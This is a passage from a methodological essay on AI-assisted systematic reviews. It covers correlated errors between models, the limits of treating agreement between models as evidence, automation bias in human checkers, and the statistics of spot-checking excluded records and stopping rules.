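*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), a second McMaster study, provides the clearest measurement for data extraction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently extracted 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Two medical students and a resident had prepared the reference answers.

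GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini in 21. Both were wrong in 15 fields, compared with about 1.4 expected if their errors were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.63. In another 28 fields both answers were incomplete, and Vivekanantha and colleagues counted nearly all of these as agreements. A person who checked only the conflicts would therefore have missed most of the incomplete answers and would have caught as few as 10 of GPT-5.2's 25 wrong answers.

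That last figure is a worst case, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers, and the conflict would then send a person back to the paper. In the study by Helms Andersen's team, Elicit and ChatGPT both erred on four items. Independent errors would have overlapped on about 1.6, so r was about 0.24. But the team found that the two tools made the identical error on only one of the four, where both omitted the change scores from one trial. Comparing the tools would have exposed all their other errors. Comparison can't expose shared errors in screening, because the only answers are "include" and "exclude", so two wrong answers always match.

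Some of the overlap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini may also come from mistakes in the reference. If the students and the resident misread a table that both models read correctly, both models would be marked wrong. The r of 0.63 is therefore probably somewhat high, and it is a rough estimate because it comes from eight papers.

Models do share errors on other tasks, however. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they were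 from different companies. A team that pairs the two best models may therefore choose two that make unusually similar mistakes.

The same pattern appears in judgements about text that are more like screening. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. Judged by the agreement between models alone, the classifications would have seemed much more reliable than they were. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. These correlations probably overstate the problem for reviews, because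 a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong at once.

Much less is known about the errors that models share with people. In *CARF* (2026), a model that was not given the human decisions disagreed with people on 11 of 14 known labelling errors from a screening project, so it would have left three (21%) unnoticed. With only 14 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 51%. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* offers indirect evidence from a review of 160 abstracts. The tool made errors on 6 of the 22 abstracts on which human reviewers had disagreed (27%) and on 23 of the other 138 (17%). The abstracts that were hard for people may also have been hard for the tool, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

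A model can also catch a study that two people missed. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews. In one, on time pressure, both people overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models included it. Overall, the evidence suggests that people and models share fewer errors than two models do, which favours keeping a person as one of the reviewers. But no study cited here gives an r for one person and one model that a team could confidently use in the formula.

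### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Many workflows treat agreement between two models as a sign that the answer is correct, and there is good evidence that this holds on average. In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer for 342 of 391 data points, and 94% of those answers were right. Where they differed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues more generally that the majority answer from separately trained models can serve as a check on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. It adds that this depends on the models' errors not being strongly correlated.

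Even in the favourable extraction study, about 20 of the 342 agreed answers were wrong, and a person who read only the conflicts would not have seen them. The researchers then gave each model the other's answer to criticise. This turned 25 of the 49 disagreements into agreements, with an accuracy of 76%. If that figure applies to the 25 new agreements, about six more wrong answers no longer appeared as conflicts. The exchange also meant that the models no longer produced their answers separately.

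Agreement between two models is evidence for an answer only if they are more likely to agree on it when it is right than when it is wrong. That condition fails when the error comes from the material both models read.

Eligibility criteria can be ambiguous. For example, the migraine protocol says "adults", and one trial recruited people aged 16 to 65. The team meant to include trials in which nearly all participants were over 18, but did not write this down. Two models apply "adults" literally and exclude the trial. Their agreement shows that this is a natural reading of the word, but does not show what the team intended. A third model would not help, because the team's intention is not in the prompt. A reviewer who had been at the protocol meeting might well notice the problem.

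Mäntylä and colleagues found similar real cases. One abstract in the time pressure review mentioned the topic only in a vague sentence about its results. The human reviewers thought the paper was clearly worth reading in full, but both models excluded it. Such failures can occur even when the wording is clear. The criteria for another review, about using AI to test software, explicitly distinguished this from testing AI systems, but both models included several papers on testing AI.

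Disagreement between two models, by contrast, can expose an ambiguity in the criteria. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend studying the disputed records before the main screening begins and using them to sharpen the criteria. In one of their reviews, a model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as outside "the software industry", whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Adding a sentence to the criteria can resolve such an ambiguity once someone notices it.

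Two models can also agree on a wrong figure because the paper contains a misprint. Suppose a migraine trial with 100 patients in each group prints 0.4 in a column headed "SD", or standard deviation, but the figure is really the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. The true standard deviation is 4.0. Two models that copy 0.4 would agree whether or not the heading was right, so their agreement confirms only that the table prints 0.4. Two careful people could make the same mistake, although an extractor who remembered that the other trials had standard deviations near 4 might query it.

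Two of the studies already described contain errors that could lead two models to agree on a wrong number if both extracted it from the abstract. The abstract of the study of Elicit and ChatGPT gives ChatGPT's recall as 90% for study design and 97% for population characteristics, but the detailed results reverse these figures. The abstract of the study of GPT-5.2 and Gemini reports that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in the results table add up to only 339 (88.3%). A reviewer who added up the table could find the second error, and so could a second model if it were instructed to check the arithmetic as well as copy the result. Giving the two reviewers different tasks may therefore reduce shared errors more than giving the same task to models from different companies.

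### Running the same model again

Lin and Yeh's pipeline runs one model twice to measure how stable its decisions are. Other researchers have measured how much a model's consistency can differ from its correctness.

Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had 12 models screen the records of two reviews five times each. Consistency between runs ranged from 0.55 to 1.0, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though they set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. The model that scored 1.0, Llama 3.3 70B, was right on 66.8% of the records in the second review, slightly below the 67.6% it would have achieved by excluding every record.

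Data extraction shows the same gap between consistency and correctness. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ran three models from 2024 on 36 studies in three sessions, two to six weeks apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave consistent answers for 56.9% of the outcome data, but only 27.8% of its outcome answers were free of error. At most 27.8% of the values could therefore have been right in all three sessions, so roughly 29% or more were consistent but faulty. Nearly all of the errors were omissions. ChatGPT-4o was less consistent (44.8%) but more often free of error (64.4%), so low consistency does not reliably indicate low accuracy either.

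Extra runs can remove some random errors. In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, one run of GPT-4 Turbo matched human reviewers on whether a paper contained the requested information for 63% of questions. Combining three runs raised this to 66%, a small gain for three times the computation. Varying the input may be more informative than repeating it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gave three models the same problems in different forms with the same meaning. The amount of agreement between a model's answers distinguished right from wrong fairly well, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A migraine team could similarly reword its criteria and see which decisions changed, although this would not reveal a misprinted standard deviation.

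Hida and colleagues recommend that a team run a model several times, accept only the unanimous decisions and send the rest to a person. They also recommend that a person check a sample of the unanimous decisions, because a badly designed prompt can produce the same error in every run.

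## Automation bias in people who check machine answers

Having a person and a model review separately saves only one of the two human readings. Many teams would rather have the model fill in the extraction form first and a person correct it, which is faster because the person does not have to work out each answer. But someone who has not worked out an answer may be less likely to notice that it is wrong.

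### Automation bias and what resembles it

Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer that one's own check should have shown to be wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that advises doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

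Suppose someone checking the migraine review accepts a standard deviation of 0.4 that should be 4.0. Automation bias is only one possible explanation. The number may have acted as an anchor, since people who see a figure first tend to settle on an answer close to it. In that case, a figure pencilled in by a colleague would have had the same effect. The checker may also have been tired, in which case they would have made more mistakes on a blank form too.

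The checker may instead have relied on the model for good reason. If the model was right about the last 200 fields, rereading every table may not be worth the time, even though an occasional error will get through. A team can defend that choice if it makes it openly. That reasoning does not justify signing off a field as checked after only a glance, or looking at the table and still preferring the model's number to the one printed there.

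To separate these explanations, researchers need items with known answers and some people who judge those items without seeing the machine's answer. They can test for anchoring by attributing the same answer to a colleague, and for fatigue by comparing early items with late ones. Few studies even include both known answers and people who judge without the machine's answer.

### Why an omission is harder to notice

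If the form gives a standard deviation of 4.0 and cites a table, the checker can confirm the number in a minute by opening the table. If the form is marked "not reported", the checker has to read the whole paper and its supplements to be sure, which can take as long as extracting the data from scratch.

Some omissions don't leave a blank field. If a migraine trial measured attacks at 12 and 24 weeks and the model extracted only the 12-week result, the form looks complete. A checker could compare every number with its source, find no mistakes, and pass the form without the 24-week result. The checker would have to suspect that something was missing before looking for it.

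### Experiments on screening and correction

The preprint *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports the experiments closest to abstract screening. The preregistered experiments had 977 participants, who were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees or Western professionals. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Every participant saw some abstracts with a prestigious journal's name, some with a less prestigious one and some with none.

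The AI appraisals biased people's decisions in all three samples, an effect the researchers call strong and consistent. Journal prestige mattered much less. It mainly led people to include more irrelevant abstracts when these carried a prestigious journal's name.

Because one group had no AI input, tiredness and difficult abstracts are unlikely to explain the result. The weak effect of prestige suggests that people do not follow every cue on the screen. But a colleague's verdict might have influenced them as much as the AI's did. Reviewers who use a real tool see both favourable and unfavourable verdicts, most of them correct, so they have better grounds for relying on it than the participants did.

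In a systematic review, the software's recommendations to exclude records are more dangerous than its recommendations to include them, because a screener who wrongly accepts an exclusion loses a study. Hiding the recommendations may not fully prevent this. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* raises the concern that the order of the records could influence decisions. A screener who knows that software has sorted 10,300 records by likely relevance can guess that it rated the 9,000th as unlikely to be relevant.

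In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a task that closely resembles data extraction. They asked 2,784 people, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong.

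Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. This extra work made them flag fewer suggestions than the other half, so they let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

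Participants' detection rate depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. For one table, only 21% accepted a correct suggestion, because confirming it required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. A checker who does not know the difference between a standard error and a standard deviation faces much the same problem.

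An accuracy of 68% is not impressive, since a participant who flagged all seven suggestions would have scored 57%. The experiment also had no group without suggestions, so it can't separate the influence of the AI's answers from the difficulty of the tables. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) included such a group in an experiment where 528 people screened résumés, the others with simulated AI recommendations. People who saw no recommendations showed little bias, while those who saw severely biased ones followed them about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). However, choosing between job candidates is less strictly defined than applying eligibility criteria, so suggestions have more room to influence the decision.

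### Earlier evidence from RobotReviewer

RobotReviewer, a machine-learning tool older than today's language models, rates a trial's risk of bias on four questions about randomisation and blinding, and highlights the text that supports each rating. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues tested it with 41 volunteers in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019). Two-thirds of the volunteers had completed at least five reviews. Each rated two trials from scratch and two with RobotReviewer's answers already filled in. They left 301 of its 328 ratings unchanged. They averaged 755 seconds per trial with the tool and 824 without it. After adjustment for differences between people, they took 25% less time with the tool.

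Some volunteers worried that reviewers would read only the highlighted text. Soboczenski and colleagues thought the volunteers had read properly, because they still spent over 12 minutes on each trial and edited more than a third of the highlights. This is reasonable evidence of effort, but it does not show whether they caught RobotReviewer's errors. They may have checked it perfectly if it was right 91% of the time, but they accepted most of its errors if it was right only 75% of the time. The researchers had no reference ratings to determine which was the case, and they used the unassisted trials only to compare speed.

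Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested RobotReviewer in two live reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, with six reviewers and 26 trials. Individual reviewers agreed with 133 of 160 RobotReviewer ratings (83%), and the final consensus matched 130 of 160 individual human ratings (81%). Jardim and colleagues concluded that RobotReviewer was as accurate as any one reviewer.

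That conclusion seems too strong. In the larger review, the organisers had told reviewers to read RobotReviewer's ratings, so the human ratings were not an independent test of the tool. The project leaders had also declined to include a fully manual arm. Several reviewers agreed that when the tool was wrong, it was "really off". Yet they never rejected most of its ratings for a trial, though they sometimes rejected most of a colleague's. This could be deference, or it could be because RobotReviewer uses two categories where people use three, which makes its ratings easier to agree with.

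| Study | Task | People checking | Comparison without the machine | Known right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* | Abstract screening | Students, graduates and professionals | Yes | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | Checking figures from tables | People recruited online | No | Yes |
| Soboczenski and colleagues | Risk-of-bias rating | Mostly experienced reviewers | For speed only | No |
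| Jardim and colleagues | Risk-of-bias rating in live reviews | Six reviewers at a public health institute | No | Only the reviewers' own consensus |

The RobotReviewer studies therefore have the most realistic participants but cannot show whether those participants were right to accept the machine's answers. The two experiments with known answers tested broader groups of people, who had less at stake than reviewers whose names will be on the paper. Reviewers may well do better, although the mammogram experiment suggests that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

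### The study within six reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two data extraction workflows under realistic conditions and with a reference standard. They ran the experiment inside six ongoing reviews at once, a design called a study within a review, and it covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. In one workflow, a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the data and a person checked them, while in the other people did everything. Adjudicators who did not know which workflow had produced an answer judged the differences.

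| | Model, then human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% (95% interval 8.4% to 9.6%) | 11.0% (10.4% to 11.7%) |
| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6% to 90.1%) | 86.5% (85.7% to 87.3%) |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% (99.0% to 99.4%) | 98.9% (98.6% to 99.1%) |

The assisted workflow also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found time hard to track consistently and had to use judgement in classifying errors. If that saving held for the migraine review's 80 trials, it would total about 55 hours. There is good evidence that this workflow is faster and at least as accurate. It seems to reduce mainly the less serious errors, since the rates of major errors were almost the same.

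Both workflows produced errors, most often missed items. This fits the table, where positive predictive value (the share of extracted items that are right) was far higher than sensitivity (here the share of available items that people or the model extracted correctly). The reviews needed about 148 data elements per study, so the assisted workflow left about 13 incorrect in each, nearly four of them major. An earlier preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the standard of comparison as "enhanced human data extraction", so that standard may also contain human mistakes.

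These results compare whole workflows, so they provide little evidence about automation bias. If checkers never changed a correct value to a wrong one, a 9.0% error rate could mean that the model was wrong 10% of the time and checkers caught a tenth of its errors, or that it was wrong 30% of the time and they caught 70%. The benefit of starting from the model's values might have outweighed even severe automation bias in the assisted workflow. Isolating the bias would require giving some people the model's wrong values to check and others a blank form for the same fields.

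The study used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024. A newer study is under way, and its protocol, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), was posted in June. It will compare two methods of extracting data from 100 trials in children. One pair of people will extract and verify the data by hand. In another pair, one person will prompt Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other will verify its output.

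The protocol also calls for comparing some of the model's answers from before the human check with the reference standard. This could show how many errors the checker caught, a figure the earlier study does not give. But the adjudicator will look only at items on which the two pairs differ, so errors that both pairs make will again go undetected.

### When checking helps

A checker can improve the data by fixing the machine's errors, or damage them by changing answers that were right. Let e be the share of machine answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the checker finds and fixes, and f the share of correct answers that the checker wrongly changes. The errors that remain are the ones the checker missed, e(1 − d), plus the ones the checker introduced, (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

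e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The migraine review has 480 numbers, six from each of 80 trials. With e at 7%, roughly otto-SR's error rate for extraction, about 34 of them are wrong. A checker who catches half leaves 17. If the checker also makes 2% of the 446 correct numbers wrong, that adds 9 errors, for a total of 26, or 5.4%. At 5%, the checker adds 22 errors, for a total of 39, or 8.2%, which is more than if nobody had checked.

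Checking reduces the number of errors only if f is below ed/(1 − e). The table gives this limit for several combinations.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Limit on f if the checker catches 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The more accurate the machine, the fewer correct answers a checker can spoil before doing more harm than good. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the checker fixes half of its errors, spoiling just over 1% of the correct answers is enough to make the data worse. Deference to the machine lowers both the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers spoiled. A suspicious checker can leave the data less accurate than one who approves everything and so changes nothing, although readers may trust the approved data more than they should.

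Beck and colleagues measured undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted (1 − d), and overcorrection, the share of right suggestions that they rejected (f). If each of the four errors in the last seven tables was of a different type, participants caught about two-thirds of them and, given their overall accuracy, must have rejected about a third of the correct suggestions. They still did far better than if they had accepted everything, because most of the suggestions were wrong. If the machine had been wrong only 7% of the time, the same rates would have produced a final error rate of about 33%. Real reviewers would surely do better, since one baffling table probably accounts for much of that third, but the calculation shows why a check that removes errors from a poor machine's work can add them to a good machine's work.

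The formula also treats every wrong change as equally harmful, which is not true of screening. If a person rereads the migraine review's 10,000 excluded abstracts, a wrong change only sends an ineligible paper to full-text reading. With d at 50% and f at 2%, the team would have to do a lot of extra work, reading about 200 more papers, to recover two of the four lost studies.

### How well the remedies work

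The most direct remedy is for people to answer before they see the machine's answer. The screening and résumé experiments support this indirectly, because participants who saw no AI verdict were free of its influence. Neither experiment tested showing people the verdict after they had answered, and people could still abandon a right answer once they saw a different one. Answering every field first also loses most of the time the machine saves. A team could instead do this only for the numbers that go into the meta-analysis, and check the rest on a form the machine has filled in.

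Teams can also require checkers to look up the source of every value. In the emissions experiment, people objected less when objecting took more work than agreeing, so a checker should have to point to the relevant table whether they accept a value or change it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging takes no extra work, though they did not test this. A link or highlight from the model makes the lookup easier but may lead the checker to the same wrong table the model used. For "not reported", there is no passage to point to, so the checker could list the sections and supplements they searched.

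The case for showing the model's uncertainty, or its reasons, is weaker. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people screened innovations with AI recommendations, some with written explanations. Mouse tracking showed that people who engaged more deeply with recommendations to fail an entry on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when there was an explanation. Explanations may encourage scrutiny, or people who already doubted a recommendation may have spent longer on it. More overrides are an improvement only if they are right more often than the answers they replace. Confidence scores, like meta-pipe's flags, also draw attention away from mistakes the model is confident about.

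Rotating the checkers should help with fatigue, and it stops one person's blind spot from affecting the whole review. But none of these studies tested it, and ten tables are too few to show how attention declines over weeks of extraction. Who the checkers are may matter more. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants' attitudes a week earlier, and those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism is not a reliable defence, however. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes a 2026 experiment in which teachers deferred to AI grading even though, on average, they disapproved of it. In the emissions experiment, offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

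Planted errors measure how well a checker is working. Beck and colleagues propose scattering altered items through a task to see whether people detect them. In the migraine review, two people could first extract 20 of the 480 numbers independently and agree on the answers. The team would then replace these with plausible wrong values, keep a list of the changes so it could reverse them later, and give the form to a checker who doesn't know which numbers were changed.

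Suppose the checker catches 14 of the 20. The estimate of d is then 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If the checker also finds 21 of the model's own errors, the model probably made about 21/0.7 = 30, so about 9 remain. At the ends of the interval, about 3 or 25 would remain. The team can estimate f in the same way, by counting how many values the checker changes among those the team knows are correct.

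This calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. A team that plants only swapped digits will probably overestimate how well its checkers catch real errors, because participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of such errors but 31% of those that required the definitions to spot. The team should therefore also plant standard errors labelled as standard deviations, results from the wrong follow-up, and values replaced with "not reported". It should spread the planted errors through the whole task, because Beck and colleagues found that three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference to how carefully people checked the next seven.

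## What a spot check can show about unread records

Planted errors measure how well people check the answers they look at, but in the migraine review nobody looks at most of the records that the machine excluded. The team can read a random sample of these records to estimate how many eligible studies are among the rest. This check takes little work and is worth doing, but finding no eligible studies in the sample shows much less than most readers would think.

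### The elusion test

The idea of spot-checking unread records comes from litigation. In many lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may hold millions. Lawyers use software to sort them, then read a random sample of what the software discarded. They call this an elusion test because the share of the sample that is relevant estimates elusion, the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

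The test suits lawsuits better than systematic reviews. Suppose the software finds 50,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000, and the sample shows that at most 1% of the discarded ones are relevant. The software has then missed at most 9,000, so its recall is at least about 85%. That may well be enough, since the law generally requires only a reasonable search. In a systematic review, eligible records are so rare that 1% of the exclusions can outnumber all the eligible studies the software kept.

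*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2026) describes a real case in which a small model excluded all 4,496 records it classified, including 172 relevant ones. Its elusion, the share of excluded records that were relevant, was only 3.8%, but its recall was zero.

### What a clean sample of 300 shows

Suppose each study has one record, and the machine has excluded 10,000 records and kept 80 eligible studies. A person reads 300 of the excluded records, chosen at random, and finds none eligible.

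If a share p of the excluded records were eligible, the probability that a sample of n records contained none of them would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on elusion is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this value is roughly 3/n for any reasonably large sample, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

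Here the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is 100 of the 10,000 exclusions. The machine may therefore have found only 80 of 180 eligible studies, a recall of 44%. This is a worst case, not an estimate, and the machine may have missed nothing. But the check is weak, because a machine that had missed 50 studies, with a recall of 62%, would still pass it about 22% of the time.

If the team wants to show that recall is at least 95%, it has to rule out five misses, because recall is 95.2% (80 of 84) if the machine missed four studies and 94.1% (80 of 85) if it missed five. When a person reads a fraction f of the exclusions, the chance that all five missed studies are among the unread records is about (1 − f)⁵, which falls to about 5% only when f reaches 45%. The team therefore has to read about 4,500 records and find no missed studies among them.

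The table gives exact bounds, which are slightly lower than the rule of three because the calculation allows for the records already read.

| Exclusions read, none eligible | Most studies the machine could have missed (95% bound) | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | 45% |
| 400 | 73 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 13 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 91% |
| 4,510 | 4 | 95% |

The second row corresponds to the migraine review. According to its attached note, a person checked 400 exclusions and found no errors. A reader can conclude from this that the machine probably found at least half of the eligible studies among the retrieved records.

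Reviews with few eligible studies are the hardest to audit by sampling. If the machine had kept 800 eligible studies, the same 300 clean records would have shown that recall was at least 89%. If it had kept only eight, a single missed study would have lowered recall to 89%, and the team would have had to read 95% of the exclusions to rule that out.

All these figures assume that the checker recognises every eligible study from its abstract. In the trial with 280 volunteers, single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies. If the checker missed that many, checking 300 records would be equivalent to checking about 260 without error, the bound would rise to 115 missed studies, and recall could be as low as 41%. These figures would be worse still if the checker tended to misjudge the same abstracts as the machine. In the review of how gaze conveys meaning, Figalová and colleagues found that seven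 of the 316 eligible records had been kept by only one of the nine screenings, so a single auditor could easily have missed them.

### Ways to read fewer records

**Stratifying by confidence.** Suppose the model flags 1,000 of its 10,000 exclusions as low-confidence. Reading those 1,000 will probably recover more missed studies than reading 1,000 at random, but it does not reduce the reading needed for a guarantee. All five misses could be among the other 9,000 records. Ruling that out requires reading a random sample of about 4,060 of them and finding no misses, which brings the total to about 5,060 records. The team saves effort only if it assumes that errors are rare among high-confidence exclusions, which is a large part of what the check was supposed to test.

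**Reweighting.** A team that samples some groups of records more heavily than others has to correct for this afterwards. The estimated number of misses in a group is N × m/n, where N is the number of exclusions in the group, n is the number read and m is the number found to be eligible. If K is the number of eligible records that the machine kept, then

estimated recall = K / (K + the sum of N × m/n over all groups)

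Reweighting can noticeably change the recall estimate. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) tested a screening rule on 120 of the 1,870 records the rule had included and 120 of the 840 it had excluded. Recall was 87.2% in this balanced sample and 93.8% after reweighting. The published rates imply that 75 of the sampled inclusions and 11 of the sampled exclusions were eligible. Each sampled inclusion represented nearly 16 records and each sampled exclusion only seven, so the unweighted figure gave too much weight to the eligible records the rule had missed.

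Reweighting requires knowing the size of each group, and it cannot make a small sample precise. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) sampled fixed numbers of records per year from three pools of rejected records and found one eligible paper. It reported only the count, not an error rate for the whole collection, which seems sensible with a single miss.

A team can also test whether the machine keeps probes, which are studies the team already knows are eligible, perhaps from an earlier review. This is far more efficient than reading exclusions, because every probe tests recall directly. If the machine keeps all of 59 probes, the lower 95% bound on its recall is 95%. Reaching that bound by reading exclusions would require a sample of 4,500 with no wrongly excluded studies. If the machine keeps all of 20 probes, the bound is 86%.

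The probes must resemble the eligible studies that the team doesn't know about. Studies that a team already knows are likely to be larger, more often cited and more clearly described, and may be easier for the machine to recognise. If the team also used them to improve its prompt, passing shows only that the prompt works on the examples it was written for. Failing a batch of probes is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but passing is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests.

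Some software ranks the records and improves the ranking as people read from the top, so the team has to decide when to stop. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) treats this decision as a hypothesis test. From the number of eligible records found so far, the team calculates how many eligible records would have to remain unread for recall to be below its target. It then reads unread records at random and stops when it has found so few eligible ones that that many are unlikely to remain.

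Suppose the migraine team has read the 3,000 highest-ranked of its 10,300 records and found 80 eligible studies. To rule out five more among the other 7,300, the team would have to read a random sample of about 3,300 and find no eligible studies in it. It would then have read 6,300 records and saved 39% of the work. On Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections, the average saving was 17%. Some tools advertise larger savings, but this one comes with a stated level of confidence.

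This confidence depends on a random sample and accurate human decisions. It also weakens if the team repeats the test after every few records, since each repetition is another chance to pass by luck. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) presents rules for legal review that avoid this problem. People first find a set number of relevant documents by random sampling, then work down the ranking until they have reached enough of those documents, which in effect represent the whole collection. Finding them is difficult for a systematic review. If under 1% of the records are eligible, a team would have to read about 7,200 at random to find 59 eligible ones.

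Many teams use a simpler rule, such as stopping after 200 irrelevant records in a row. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, Eicher and da Silva (2026) cite evidence from education research that such rules can recover a high proportion of relevant abstracts, but that results vary with the algorithm and the collection. They conclude that nobody should treat such a stopping rule as general.

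### Three audits from 2026

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using language models to decide whether software behaves correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 titles and abstracts, keeping 178 and excluding 2,067. Two people then independently screened all 178 kept records and a random 207 of the excluded ones, without seeing the model's decisions. They eventually agreed to retain 115 of these 385 records, and the model had kept 114 of those, a recall of 99.1%.

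The 99.1% recall figure holds for the whole collection only if none of the 1,860 unread exclusions was relevant. The reviewers read every record the model had kept but only a tenth of its exclusions, so the one miss they found suggests about ten among all the exclusions. Estimated recall is therefore 114 of 124, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval for elusion is wide, from 0.01% to 2.66%. At the upper end, the unread exclusions would contain about 50 more relevant records and recall would be about 69%.

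Mughal and Bilal are open about all of this. They project about nine further misses, give the interval and publish the full table of counts that makes the recalculation possible. Madeyski and colleagues found full counts in only 24% of the 29 papers they examined on screening with language models. Still, a reader who sees "99.1% recall" in a summary table could easily mistake it for the recall of the whole screening.

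Their method of settling disagreements may also have favoured the model. When one person chose "exclude" and the other "maybe", the record counted as an exclusion. The agreement figures imply about 29 such splits, but they don't show how many were in the sample of 207. If two of the splits in the sample had counted as misses, the estimate would have risen to about 30 misses and recall would have fallen to 79%. But only 54 of the 115 retained records proved eligible on full text, so many of the estimated misses might have been excluded at that stage anyway.

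Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used their audit to decide where to read more for *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of the heat that buildings, traffic and people release in cities. Claude Opus screened 3,035 records and rated its confidence in each decision as high, medium or low. People checked the 25 low-confidence rejections. The same model then rescreened the other 2,497 rejections and flagged 154, of which 25 proved relevant. The team sampled 150 of the 2,343 records that the model had rejected twice.

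Of the 60 medium-confidence rejections in the sample, nine looked doubtful, but none proved relevant on full text. The team decided that nine doubtful cases were too many, so it reviewed all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and found 12 additional relevant papers. A sample with no relevant papers can show little about the records outside it. If there were 600 medium-confidence rejections, for example, a random sample of 60 would miss all 12 papers about 28% of the time.

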